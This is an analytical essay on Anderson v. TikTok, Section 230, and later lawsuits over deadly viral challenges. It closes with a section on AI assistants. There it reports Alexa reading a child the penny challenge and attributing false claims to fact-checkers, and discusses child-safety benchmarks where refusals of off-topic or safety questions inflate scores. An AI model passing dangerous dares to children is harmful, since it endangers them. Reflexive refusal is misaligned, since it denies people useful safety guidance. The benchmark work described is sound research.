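The three-judge panel heard the case in January 2024. Before it ruled, the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, a dispute over Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. According to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, all nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts hadn't analysed the free-speech challenges properly. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion also discussed how the First Amendment applies to feeds. In a passage quoted by Reason, she wrote that platforms "produce their own distinctive compilations of expression" when they choose and order posts.

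The panel relied on this when it revived Anderson's case on 27 August 2024. The majority's argument, which Shwartz (2024), in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc*, wrote for herself and one colleague, has five steps:

1. Section 230 protects a platform only if the lawsuit is about information that someone else provided. It doesn't protect the platform's own expression, which the majority calls first-party speech.
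2. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court treated a feed as the platform's own expression if the algorithm reflects editorial judgments about which posts to include and how to present them.
3. TikTok conceded that the algorithm described in the complaint was indistinguishable from the ones in *Moody*.
4. If the feed is TikTok's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's own expression under Section 230.
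5. Anderson is suing over TikTok's recommendation of the video to Nylah. The recommendation is TikTok's first-party speech, so Section 230 doesn't block the claim.

The third step matters because the Supreme Court declined in *Moody* to say whether an algorithm is expressive if it responds "solely to how users act online". The Third Circuit held that TikTok's algorithm, as the complaint describes it, does *not* respond solely to user behaviour. It also uses a person's age, other demographic details and other data, and TikTok makes choices about what to promote. Some press accounts mistakenly report the opposite.

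TikTok presumably made the concession to gain the constitutional protection that *Moody* seemed to offer. Because of the concession, the court never had to examine how the feed works. That could have been a difficult question, because the leaked scoring formula combines predictions based on users' behaviour with weights that the company chooses, so one could fairly describe it either as following users or as applying the company's preferences.

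### What the footnotes leave open

The ruling is narrower than its main argument suggests. Shwartz notes that Nylah didn't ask for the video. If she had found it through TikTok's search function, the court might have seen TikTok more as a repository of other people's videos than as a promoter of them. The majority didn't decide whether Section 230 covers search results or claims unrelated to the algorithm, and left any such claims to the district court.

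In *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, rejects the distinction between search and feed. He points out that a search engine also selects and ranks, so by the majority's logic its results should be first-party speech too. The majority says the recommendation to Nylah didn't depend on any "specific user input", but it doesn't define the phrase. Following a creator or watching a similar video to the end might count.

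Goldman's objection is a good one. The majority's test depends on whether the platform expressed something, and a platform can express something through its search results. Whether a child searched for a dare or was shown it unasked could matter a great deal in deciding who is to blame, but that is a difference in what the child wanted.

### Judge Matey's route

The third judge, Paul Matey, agreed that most of the case could go ahead but did not rely on *Moody*. In a separate opinion, he examined what "publisher" meant to Congress in 1996, beginning with the history of the telegraph. Telegraph companies were ordinarily not responsible for the messages they carried, but they could be liable if they knew a message was harmful. The CompuServe and Prodigy rulings drew a similar line between distributors, who are liable only for what they know or should know about, and publishers, who are liable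 regardless.

Matey concludes that Congress used "publisher" in this sense. On his reading, Section 230 stops courts from holding a platform liable merely for hosting a harmful post, but it leaves the older liability of distributors in place. He thinks the court in *Zeran* was wrong to treat distributors as a kind of publisher. He also regards a targeted recommendation as the platform's own conduct, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

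The three opinions would treat TikTok's alleged acts as follows:

| What TikTok allegedly did | Diamond | Majority | Matey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted blackout challenge videos | Protected | Left to the district court | Protected |
| Kept hosting them after learning that children had died | Protected | Left to the district court | Not protected |
| Recommended one to Nylah | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

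Matey's approach centers on the company's knowledge, which may be hard to prove. He writes that TikTok "knew that Nylah would watch" because its algorithm had selected the videos for her. But the algorithm can select a video that nobody at the company has seen, so what TikTok's staff knew about the challenge would be more relevant. Beckerman's Senate testimony, given less than two months before Nylah's death, could help Anderson show that TikTok had heard about the danger and looked for it, but it could also help TikTok argue that it didn't know the videos were there.

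Goldman objects to Matey's reading because the law refers to a "speaker" as well as a "publisher", and because a congressional committee endorsed *Zeran* in 2002. Matey answers that courts in the 1990s often used "speaker" to refer to the same strict liability that publishers faced. The committee's comment is also weak evidence, because it came six years after Congress passed the law and concerned a different bill.

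Matey's reading also has a practical problem. If a platform becomes liable as soon as it knows about a harmful post, anyone who wants a post taken down can complain, and the platform's safest response is usually to delete it. Such deletions might be worth it for videos that have killed children, but they are harder to accept for restaurant reviews or accusations against politicians, which his reading would also cover.

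### Can a feed be both the platform's speech and someone else's?

Most critics of the majority dispute the fourth step. They accept that a feed can be the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, but deny that this resolves any question about Section 230.

The clearest version of this argument is in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2024), which five other organisations joined. It uses the example of a newspaper that prints a reader's letter. Choosing the letter is an editorial judgment, and the First Amendment stops the government from dictating it. But if the letter defames someone, the victim may be able to sue the newspaper for publishing the reader's words. Section 230 was meant to remove that liability for online services. So the same act can be both the platform's protected expression and the publication of information provided by another.

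This is a convincing answer to the majority, which offers little more than "it follows" to connect the First Amendment to Section 230. It also helps explain how TikTok can rely on both laws to defend its feeds, even though the two claims sound contradictory.

The majority's reasoning may also be too broad. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank that supported TikTok's request for a rehearing, points out that *Moody* also treats the decision to host or block a post as expression. If all expression is first-party speech, a platform would lose its protection merely by hosting a video, and Section 230 would protect almost nothing. Daphne Keller of Stanford makes the same point in MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms*.

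*Moody* is also an odd source for such a large change, because it never mentions Section 230. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) adds that the phrase "first-party speech" doesn't appear in *Moody*'s majority opinion or any concurrence. The Supreme Court had agreed to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but resolved the case without answering. EFF thinks the justices are unlikely to have answered the question by implication a year later in *Moody*.

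The ruling also conflicts with earlier decisions, as the majority partly admits. Shwartz writes that it "may be in tension" with *Green* and may depart from the views of seven other appeals courts. She distinguishes *Green* because that case didn't involve recommendations and came before *Moody*. The ruling conflicts most directly with *Force* and *Dyroff*, since both concerned software that selects content for users. The other rulings she cites take a broad view of what publishers do, but most concern different acts, such as removing a page or failing to protect young users.

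Goldman complains that the panel held no new hearing after *Moody* and may not have had complete briefing. The majority takes TikTok's concession from a filing that addressed *Moody*, so the parties did at least discuss the case in writing.

### The case for the result

Supporters of the ruling often begin with an argument about fairness. Daniel Solove, a law professor who writes the blog TeachPrivacy, objects that social media companies call themselves speakers when the law protects speakers, then deny it when someone tries to hold them responsible. Shwartz cites a similar complaint by Justice Clarence Thomas. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* describes *Moody* as a victory that later hurt the platforms.

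The two positions do look opportunistic, but that doesn't show what Section 230 means. Rozenshtein (2024) replies in *Section 230 Isn’t the First Amendment for the Internet* that the law doesn't prohibit hypocrisy. Congress was free in 1996 to give platforms more protection than the Constitution requires, so the question is whether it did. Rozenshtein agrees with the outcome and thinks Matey's historical approach is the better way to reach it.

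EPIC, the privacy group that backed California's feed law, takes a similar position for a different reason. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, argues that the court could have used the ordinary three-part test. Anderson is suing over how TikTok designed the system that sent a blackout video to her daughter, not merely because the video was on TikTok. On this view, the design is TikTok's own conduct, whether or not it counts as speech.

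McBrien worries that treating the feed as speech will make it harder to regulate, because the First Amendment limits how legislatures can regulate speech. He also accuses the court of ignoring *Moody*'s reservation about algorithms that merely follow users' behaviour. This is a little unfair, because Shwartz discusses the reservation and relies on TikTok's concession to set it aside. But a concession in one lawsuit is a poor basis for a general rule about feeds. Judge Davila, in the California cases, thought the personalised part of a feed was probably not expression.

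If other judges agree with Davila, the majority's reasoning could help TikTok. A feed that isn't expression can't be first-party speech, so a court that followed only the majority's argument might again protect recommendations under Section 230. The approaches McBrien and Matey prefer avoid this problem because they treat the recommendation as conduct.

### Did the harm come from the video or the recommendation?

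Diamond and McBrien apply much the same test but disagree about whether Anderson's claim is really about the video. Each has a reasonable argument. A juggling lesson sent by the same software wouldn't have hurt Nylah, which suggests that the danger came from what a user had posted. But the video couldn't have hurt her if it had stayed on a profile she never visited. If the complaint is accurate, her death required both the video and the recommendation.

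Courts have used different rules to decide when a platform is protected from claims involving users' content. Under *Force*, a platform loses its protection only if it "directly and materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful. A recommender system doesn't change the video, so a recommendation would almost never meet that test. In *Internet Brands*, the Ninth Circuit cautioned against blocking every claim in which users' content is one of the causes, since it is a cause of nearly everything a platform does. Anderson's lawyers preferred a test based on what the platform would have to do to avoid liability. Under that test, a claim treats the platform as a publisher if the platform would have to remove or edit posts, but not if it could leave every post in place and change its product instead.

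Anderson has a good argument on that question, because TikTok could have kept the video out of children's feeds without removing it from its service. But her argument works only if choosing where to put a post isn't part of publishing, and newspapers have always chosen where to put their articles. Her lawyers pointed out that The New York Times doesn't send each reader a different paper. EFF answers that putting an article on the front page is also a recommendation.

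Any rule for recommendations also has to distinguish them from ordinary ways of displaying posts. During the argument in *Gonzalez*, Justice Kagan observed that nobody can present content without choosing what comes first. TechFreedom quotes law professor Ryan Calo's warning that a platform could then be liable even for listing posts alphabetically. It takes the Supreme Court's silence in that case as a sign that no sound line exists. The silence is weak evidence of that, because the reason the justices gave was that the complaint stated "little if any claim for relief" even without Section 230.

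A court could deny Section 230 protection to personalised recommendations. The For You page selects videos using data about the viewer, allegedly including her age, whereas an alphabetical list is the same for everyone. The US government proposed a version of this test in *Gonzalez*, but several justices seemed unconvinced. The text of Section 230 doesn't mention personalisation, and the test would leave hard cases, such as personalised search results. Still, it fits the complaint about Nylah better than a test based on expression, because the alleged wrong is that TikTok's system chose this video for this child.

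The critics' predictions about the wider effects are harder to assess. EFF expects platforms to recommend less and remove more if they can be sued over recommendations. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* stresses that smaller platforms may be unable to afford a long case even if they would eventually win. Both concerns are plausible, because one of Section 230's main benefits is that it ends lawsuits early. But Anderson wants platforms to recommend fewer dangerous dares to children. The drawback would be that cautious platforms might also restrict anything resembling a dare, including safety warnings, news reports and harmless stunts.

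### What Anderson still had to prove

TikTok asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had made "the 26 words that built the Internet a nullity", according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Seeks Full Circuit Rehearing of ‘Blackout’ Challenge Suit* (2024). The court refused on 23 October 2024, according to EFF. The refusal left the ruling in force for federal courts in the Third Circuit, but doesn't mean the other judges endorsed the reasoning.

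Anderson still had to win the case, which later moved to California. Diamond had not ruled on TikTok's other arguments, including that the complaint stated no valid claim under state law. A court would have to decide whether an app and its algorithm count as a product, and whether TikTok's were defective. Anderson would need evidence that the For You page showed Nylah the video and that seeing it led to her attempt. TikTok could also raise the First Amendment as a defence, and the majority made this easier by calling the recommendation TikTok's own speech.

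## What has happened to such lawsuits since Anderson?

Since August 2024, the parties have mostly argued about whether these cases can go ahead, so the evidence has hardly come up. Families suing over dangerous challenges have had mixed results. A New York mother won an early ruling against TikTok and Meta, a group in California lost outright, and Anderson's case went to a judge who had already rejected claims much like hers.

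### Anderson's move to California

In 2022 a panel of federal judges began sending Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a judge in Northern California, lawsuits about young people's addiction to social media. This arrangement, called multidistrict litigation (MDL), puts similar federal cases before one judge for the stages before trial. TikTok wanted Anderson's case included, against Anderson's wishes.

Anderson argued that her claims did not rest on addiction, since she had never alleged that Nylah was addicted to TikTok. Her more serious objection was that Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed every claim about using algorithms to choose which videos to show each user, when Anderson had just persuaded an appeals court that Section 230 did not block such claims. In 2023, the judge had held that Section 230 blocked claims over recommendation algorithms but not claims that platforms had failed to warn users about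 addiction, according to MediaPost's *Meta, YouTube And Other Platforms Must Face Lawsuit Over Harm To Teens*.

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* of 2 June 2025 moved the case anyway. The panel found allegations about addiction "woven throughout the complaint", including one that TikTok had intended its app to addict users. It also noted that the other families had already blamed platforms for promoting the blackout challenge in their joint complaint, and that the California litigation included a suit over a 13-year-old who had died attempting it. On the algorithm ruling, the panel replied that the failure-to-warn claims had survived and would require much of the same evidence, and that appeals were pending. It added that Gonzalez Rogers could send the case back if it didn't fit.

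The panel was right that the cases overlap, but I would not call its answer to the main objection a full one.

Anderson's case goes beyond failure to warn, and she won her appeal on the part about the feed. The panel didn't address whether Gonzalez Rogers must follow the Third Circuit's ruling. Courts normally treat a point decided on appeal as settled for the rest of the same case, which helps Anderson, but the Third Circuit's rulings don't otherwise bind a judge in California.

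The transfer covers only the stages before trial, so a trial would normally take place back in Pennsylvania. That trial could be a long way off, since the California litigation, by then some 2,400 lawsuits, was only reaching its first trial in August 2026, in which four states were suing Meta. The first trials for school districts are due in February 2027, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026).

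### Why the companies can't appeal early

The appeals ended on 10 August 2026 without a ruling on algorithms. Gonzalez Rogers had allowed most of the claims by states and school districts to continue. Meta immediately appealed, and TikTok joined. In *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges held that the companies had appealed too soon.

A party to an American lawsuit normally gets one appeal, after the trial court has finished with the case. A narrow exception allows an earlier appeal of a ruling that settles a question for good, is separate from the merits, and could not be corrected after a trial. Government officials, for example, can have immunity from suit, a right not to stand trial that they would lose if a trial took place. Meta argued that Section 230 gives online services the same right, but the judges held that it provides only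 a defence to liability. If a trial judge wrongly rejects that defence, an appeals court can still overturn the verdict.

Meta relied partly on a sentence in Section 230 about conflicting state laws: "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed". If the second half already rules out liability, the first half seems to rule out being sued. The judges thought Congress might have repeated itself to be safe, and they cited other laws in which it had explicitly granted immunity from suit.

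They also noted that Gonzalez Rogers had expressed "skepticism" about the failure-to-warn claims and let them continue only "for now". This matters for Anderson because the panel that moved her case had relied on those claims having survived.

The judges also dismissed the plaintiffs' appeals against the parts of the ruling that favored the companies. The Ninth Circuit therefore did not decide whether Section 230 blocks claims about recommendation algorithms in these cases.

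The ruling still helps families, because a company that fails to get a case dismissed must now usually go through discovery, when each side must hand over internal documents, before it can appeal. EPIC welcomes the ruling for this reason in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). A family whose whole case is dismissed can still appeal immediately, as Anderson did.

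EFF thinks the ruling will hurt people who post online. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services with less money than Meta will have to fund long lawsuits that Section 230 should ultimately defeat, and will take down users' posts to avoid them. The cost is real, but the ruling affects only cases where a trial judge has already refused to dismiss a claim. Judges can still throw out weak claims at the start, and they can give a company permission to appeal early if the legal question is close. The Tenth Circuit, the only other federal appeals court to decide the point, reached the same conclusion in 2016.

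By late August Meta had asked the Supreme Court to take the case. That petition is about when companies can appeal, so even a win for Meta wouldn't necessarily settle whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

### Bogard and the reporting tools

*Bogard v. TikTok* shows that a case can depend heavily on which part of a platform a family challenges. Mason Bogard's mother and others sued TikTok and YouTube in 2023, after reporting choking videos that the companies then left online. They argued that the reporting tools were defective products because the tools kept failing to identify violations, and did not sue over a recommendation.

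Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi dismissed the case but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. In December 2025 she dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend, according to King & Spalding (2025), the law firm that represented TikTok.

Goldman's *District Court Again Rejects Plaintiffs' Attempts to Manufacture Common Law Notice-and-Takedown Duties* describes DeMarchi's reasons. The plaintiffs alleged that the reporting tools were defective because they produced wrong decisions about which videos to remove, so the companies could fix the defect only by removing more videos. Deciding what to remove is a publisher's job, she reasoned, and Section 230 protects it. She distinguished an earlier case against Twitter, in which the Ninth Circuit had allowed a claim about the design of a reporting system, because the Bogard plaintiffs weren't complaining that the tools were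 hard to find or use.

The plaintiffs also claimed that three of the companies' statements about reviewing and removing videos were misleading. Section 230 didn't block these claims, because a company can correct a statement without changing how it moderates. But the claims failed because the plaintiffs hadn't met the ordinary requirements for misrepresentation, such as alleging that they had relied on the statements.

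DeMarchi also held that the companies had not caused the distress that the plaintiffs said they felt from watching the videos, because the plaintiffs had searched for the videos in order to report them. Anderson's claim is about a child's death after a video that, she alleges, the child never searched for.

Goldman calls the *Bogard* decision a silent rejection of *Anderson*. DeMarchi held that Section 230 and the First Amendment both protected the same conduct, whereas the Third Circuit treated a platform's own expression as outside Section 230. The two courts' reasoning conflicts, but their outcomes are compatible because the Third Circuit did not decide whether a platform is liable for merely hosting a video, which is close to what the *Bogard* plaintiffs complained about. Goldman expected the Ninth Circuit to hear the case next.

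### Subway surfing in New York

Zackery Nazario died at 15 after climbing on top of a moving subway train. His mother, Norma Nazario, sued TikTok and Meta, alleging that the companies had used their algorithms to deliberately target him with videos of "subway surfing". On 27 June 2025 a New York trial judge refused to dismiss her case under Section 230.

The companies cited earlier rulings that protected algorithms because they treated content neutrally or responded to users' actions. Pospis Law's *Section 230 Did Not Bar Claims Against TikTok & Meta* (2025) explains that the judge distinguished those rulings because of what Nazario alleged about her son. That allegation may be hard to prove. If his feed filled with train stunts just because he had watched a few to the end, the case will look much more like the ones the companies cited.

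An appeals court heard the companies' challenge on 26 February 2026. According to amNewYork's *After a teen's subway surfing death, appeals panel debates courts' role*, their lawyer compared the feeds to a newspaper that puts a story on its front page because readers want it, and Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether the comparison still holds when the reader is a minor. Runyeon (2026), in *TikTok Faces Hot Bench In 'Subway Surfing' Death Appeal*, reports that the judges asked the companies many questions, but tough questions don't reliably predict how judges will rule. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

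### The British parents in Delaware

Four British parents sued TikTok in a Delaware state court in February 2025. The case now covers five British children, including Jools Sweeney and Archie Battersbee, and one American child. The parents allege that the children died attempting the blackout challenge after TikTok pushed it to them.

Fosse 107's *Mother suing TikTok over son's death describes deeply painful hearing* reports that the parents believe their children saw the challenge on TikTok but have no proof. They hope to get it through discovery, so they need the lawsuit to go ahead to find out whether it exists. TikTok says it has probably deleted the data under privacy rules.

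Their cases aren't equally strong. The coroner in Archie's case heard no evidence that he was doing the challenge, and an American jury would probably learn of that. The new inquest into Jools's death may turn up evidence that the first one missed.

TikTok asked the Delaware judge to dismiss the suit at a hearing on 16 January 2026. It argued that the parents had sued American companies that don't run the app in the United Kingdom, and that the First Amendment bars liability for other people's videos. The first argument doesn't concern algorithms, so the judge could dismiss the suit without addressing *Anderson*. The judge appears not to have ruled by early December.

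### Which courts have followed Anderson?

Few courts have followed Anderson. Cahill's *NY Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes a "growing list" of courts that disagree with it. The main appeal rulings since Anderson differ partly because they concern different claims.

| Court | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit, 2025 | *M.P. v. Meta* | Section 230 blocks claims that Facebook's algorithm radicalised a mass murderer |
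| New York appeals court, July 2025 | *Patterson v. Meta* | Section 230 and the First Amendment block similar claims against several platforms |
| Massachusetts's top court, March 2026 | *Commonwealth v. Meta* | Section 230 does not block the state's claims about addictive design |
| Ninth Circuit, 2026 | *Doe v. Meta* | Section 230 applies to claims over violence in Myanmar |

*Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230* reports that the judges in *Doe* applied Section 230 but criticised it. Some judges evidently dislike the broad reading of the law even when they feel obliged to follow it.

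*Patterson* is the most direct response to *Anderson*. Survivors and relatives of people killed in a racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 sued the platforms that the 18-year-old gunman had used. They said that addictive features had isolated him and left him open to radicalisation. Three of the five judges rejected this because they found it implausible that addictive features, regardless of content, had led him to commit mass murder. They thought the claims were really about racist posts by other users.

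The majority added that the plaintiffs would lose even if a feed counted as the platform's own speech, because the First Amendment would then protect it. They called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the platforms' favour. The two dissenting judges thought the complaints were about the apps' design and a jury should hear them.

The case is now before New York's highest court, where the state's Attorney General supports the plaintiffs in *Brief for Office of the New York State Attorney General* (2026). She argues that the majority confused what Section 230 covers with what caused the shooting, which is normally a question for a jury. This is a fair criticism, because a weak causal claim should fail for lack of proof, whether or not the defendant is a website. The court's decision will also affect Norma Nazario, whose case raises the same questions under New York law.

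The Supreme Court hasn't resolved the disagreement. EPIC reports that by August 2026 the Court had refused all the recent petitions about Section 230. A platform's protection therefore still depends partly on where a family sues.

### What a family still has to prove

A family that gets past Section 230 still has to prove its case. Under strict product liability, it must first persuade a court that an app is a product. The New York Attorney General argues that platforms design, market and profit from their apps just as manufacturers do with physical goods. The dissenting judges in *Patterson* agreed that the apps are products, and the majority didn't decide the question. A family can avoid that question by suing for negligence, as Anderson also does, but then it must show that the company was careless.

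The family must also identify a defect, and recent verdicts suggest juries will accept that a platform's design can be at fault. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded a woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube, and New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta. Neither verdict tested TikTok's feed. *TikTok settles second addiction case* (Stan, 2026) reports that TikTok reached a confidential settlement with a Florida teenager shortly before a trial in July. *TikTok settles three addiction lawsuits as new case blames social media* (TechSpot, 2026) reports further settlements in August.

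Addiction cases also have an advantage over blackout cases, because the plaintiffs can argue that endless scrolling would have harmed them whatever the videos showed. Nylah's mother can't argue this, because her claim depends on what the video showed. She has to argue that the way the feed chose videos for a ten-year-old was defective, for example because TikTok could have kept dangerous dares out of young children's feeds and didn't. If she argues instead that TikTok should have spotted and deleted this particular video, her claim becomes more like the one in *Bogard*.

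TikTok's knowledge matters most for the claims of negligence and failure to warn. Beckerman's Senate testimony shows that TikTok had heard of the blackout challenge before Nylah died. Anderson would need to show more, such as reports from staff that the videos were reaching children. Internal records can contain this kind of evidence. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes court records in which employees warned about minors appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to see. One executive complained of "fighting about fixing this for months". Those warnings weren't about challenges, so they don't show what TikTok knew about the blackout videos.

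Causation will probably be the hardest thing to prove. A family has to show that the feed played the video, that the child then copied it, and that the child probably wouldn't have tried the act otherwise. A viewing history could establish the first point. Anderson sued within five months of Nylah's death, so she may have a better chance of getting that history than the British parents, who sued years later. The other two points depend on what else the child had seen and heard. If classmates had already dared a boy to try it, as happened to Griffin McGrath, a jury might reasonably doubt that a video caused him to try it.

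A company can still raise a First Amendment defence. The result may depend on whether the court follows Judge Davila or the Third Circuit in deciding if a personalised feed is expression.

A failure-to-warn claim avoids some of these difficulties, because TikTok could have told parents about the challenge without changing what the feed showed. The family would have to prove that a warning would have helped. That is plausible, since so few of the parents in CDC's cases had heard of the game. But a parent would have had to see the warning in time, and Nylah's mother alleges that only a few days passed between the first choking video and the attempt.

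## Can an AI assistant pass on a dangerous challenge?

At least one AI assistant has passed on a dangerous challenge. In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's Alexa for a challenge, and it read out a description of the penny challenge that it had found on the web. She did not get the challenge from a recommender system or a video.

### How Alexa came to suggest the penny challenge

The girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, were stuck indoors in bad weather. They had been following a PE teacher's challenges on YouTube, such as lying down and rolling over while holding a shoe on one foot. BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* reports that the girl wanted another and asked Alexa for "a challenge to do".

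Alexa said it had found its answer on the web, named the site ourcommunitynow.com, and read out a sentence that began "The challenge is simple" and described the dare. The Jerusalem Post traced the sentence to a January 2020 article warning parents about the penny challenge. Arab News quotes two warnings that Alexa left out, a headline that began "Watch Out, Parents" and, just after the extract, the words "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!"

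Amazon didn't publicly explain how Alexa chose the sentence, so the search step below is a guess. The other steps are fairly clear from Alexa's answer.

| Step | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Challenge" can mean a puzzle, an exercise or a viral dare | Asking the girl what she meant, or offering activities that staff had chosen |
| Search | Alexa probably matched the word "challenge" to a news story about a dare | Searching only pages that offer activities for children |
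| Extract | Alexa took one sentence and left out the warnings around it | Checking the headline and the next few sentences |
| Safety check | No filter stopped a sentence about touching live metal | A filter for physical danger |
| Listener | The answer wasn't adapted to a child | A more cautious setting for shared family devices |

Fixing any one of these steps would probably have prevented the dangerous answer, but better journalism would not have, because the article already carried clear warnings. After the incident, the site again told readers not to do the dare, in a sentence that began "Do not" and then described the whole act. Software that dropped those two words would have turned the new warning into the same dangerous answer.

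Alexa retrieved existing text rather than generating new text. A person had written the sentence and Alexa repeated it accurately, which shows that a system can give dangerous advice without inventing anything.

Livdahl shouted "No, Alexa, no!" and said her daughter was too smart to try the challenge. The incident became public because she was in the room and posted about it. Amazon's customer-service account first asked her to send details through a link. The company later told the BBC that it had fixed the error as soon as it became aware of it, and Romper's *Mom Says Amazon Alexa Suggested Her Daughter Touch A Penny* adds that Amazon was taking steps to prevent similar cases.

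Alexa had quoted sources misleadingly before. The Jerusalem Post reports that Andrew Percy, a British MP, complained in November 2020 that Alexa answered questions about Jews with selective quotations. In one answer, Alexa read out an antisemitic conspiracy theory and attributed it to palwatch.org, the site of a group that monitors Palestinian media.

A very similar failure appeared almost three years after the penny incident. Full Fact (2024), a British fact-checking charity, found that Alexa was reading out false claims from its articles and naming Full Fact as the source. One was that a research facility in Alaska had generated the Northern Lights. Full Fact puts each claim and its verdict in separate boxes, labelled in a standard format that software can read. Alexa had apparently read the claim without the verdict. Alexa did get at least one answer right. Google Assistant also presented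 a false claim as Full Fact's once, when the charity's staff asked it specifically for information from their site.

Amazon said it was working on the problem, and later the same day Full Fact could no longer reproduce the first wrong answers. But Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* describes further examples, one of which was still uncorrected on 28 October. Amazon may have been correcting individual answers without fixing the underlying fault. If so, changing the answer about the penny challenge would have done little to stop Alexa from reading out another dare.

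### Four ways an AI system can spread a dare

Current AI assistants can repeat a dare from their training data, retrieve one from the web, invent one, or make pictures or video that contribute to a trend.

A language model learns from a huge amount of text, which probably includes news stories about detergent capsules and the choking game. It may repeat parts of those stories when someone asks for a challenge. This is harder to correct than Alexa's error because the answer may not come from a single article.

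Many assistants also search the web before they answer. Unlike Alexa in 2021, they usually combine several pages into a summary, which may keep a warning that a one-sentence extract would lose. Whether this helps also depends on how the system weighs its sources. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), an assessment by an American children's media charity, found that Google's AI answers gave forums and social media posts the same authority as medical institutions. A system like that could give a forum post calling a dare harmless as much weight as a fire marshal's warning.

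A model can also invent a dare that nobody has posted. If a boy asks for a scary challenge that his friends haven't seen, the model might combine risks such as heights, speed and breath-holding in a new way. The result would have no name or hashtag for a filter to recognise, so the model would need to identify what makes the act dangerous.

There is some evidence that older models were bad at spotting the danger in unfamiliar ideas. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) reports that models struggled with examples such as a child who wants a dog to pull their skateboard by a rope tied to its collar, or who asks how many helium balloons to tie to themselves. Inventing a challenge that is exciting but safe is probably harder than seeing the danger in one a child has already suggested.

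Unlike the other three, image and video generators can help spread a challenge without suggesting it to the user. Someone who already wants to join a trend can use them to make a new post, which a recommender system can then show to other people.

### The cost of deleting dares from training data

Removing material about dangerous challenges from a model's training data would make the model less likely to recite a known dare, but also worse at recognising one.

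Suppose a girl writes that everyone at school is doing the blackout challenge and asks whether it is safe to try once. A model with information about the deaths can tell her clearly not to do it and suggest talking to an adult, while one with no information about the challenge might mistake it for a game played with the lights off. The informed model can also recognise the same act under a new name, or tell a worried parent that Momo was a hoax.

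Filtering would be difficult because warnings and instructions are often in the same article. A filter strict enough to remove the sentence that Alexa read would probably remove the rest of the page, including the advice to parents. An assistant with web access could still find the article, but would have less background knowledge to help it judge it.

It seems better to keep information about dares in the training data and train models in how to answer. Developers could still remove pages that contain only detailed instructions, since the data needs to show that an act is deadly but not the best way to do it.

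### What the benchmarks measured

A child-safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or conversations with a method for scoring a model's answers. Researchers have published several since early 2025. These benchmarks provide useful evidence about how models respond to children, but little about dares.

Khoo and colleagues, who work for Singapore's Government Technology Agency, tested most directly how models handle physical danger. They wrote 299 questions that a child might ask, 50 of them in a category called "Danger". These included how to fix an electric socket that isn't working and whether a phone can be recharged in a microwave. They tested six models with four sets of background instructions. The first described the model only as a teaching assistant for children. The second made it a maths tutor for 12-year-olds. The third added an instruction not to answer anything irrelevant,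 and the fourth added a further instruction to keep answers safe and appropriate for the child's age.

The table shows how often each model refused the questions about danger.

| Model | Teaching assistant | Maths tutor | Maths tutor, relevant questions only | The same, plus safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 38% | 94% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 8% | 32% | 66% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 48% | 94% | 70% |
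| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% | 34% | 62% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 24% | 76% | 58% |
| R1 distilled (Llama 3.3 70B) | 16% | 22% | 24% | 18% |

Khoo and colleagues take GPT-4o mini's 2% refusal rate as a sign that it often complies with requests for instructions in dangerous behaviour. The scoring doesn't support this, because they had another model label each response as either a refusal or an answer, and anything that engaged with the question generally counted as an answer. A model that told a child never to put a phone in a microwave, because it could catch fire, would apparently have failed. GPT-4o mini's answers to the other 98% of questions could therefore include a lot of good safety advice.

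The high refusal rates are also less reassuring than they look. A maths tutor that ignores irrelevant questions will refuse to discuss a broken socket because it is off topic, just as it would refuse to discuss football. All six models refused less often after the researchers added the instruction to be safe and age-appropriate. They may have begun explaining the danger instead, but we can't tell from the refusal rates.

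*Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) used a better test, in which people judged whether each answer was harmful. It had 200 prompts, half for younger children and half for teenagers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave safe responses about 95% of the time, GPT-4o about 94.5% and Mistral-7B, a small open model, 71.5%. But only four prompts, all in the younger group, fell under advice to do something unethical or unsafe, so we can learn almost nothing about dares from the results. The researchers also adapted many prompts from collections of attacks written with adults in mind.

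In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested newer models, most of them small or inexpensive, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They wrote 500 questions that children aged seven to 11 might ask, 50 of them about physical health and safety. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, clear language and emotional support.

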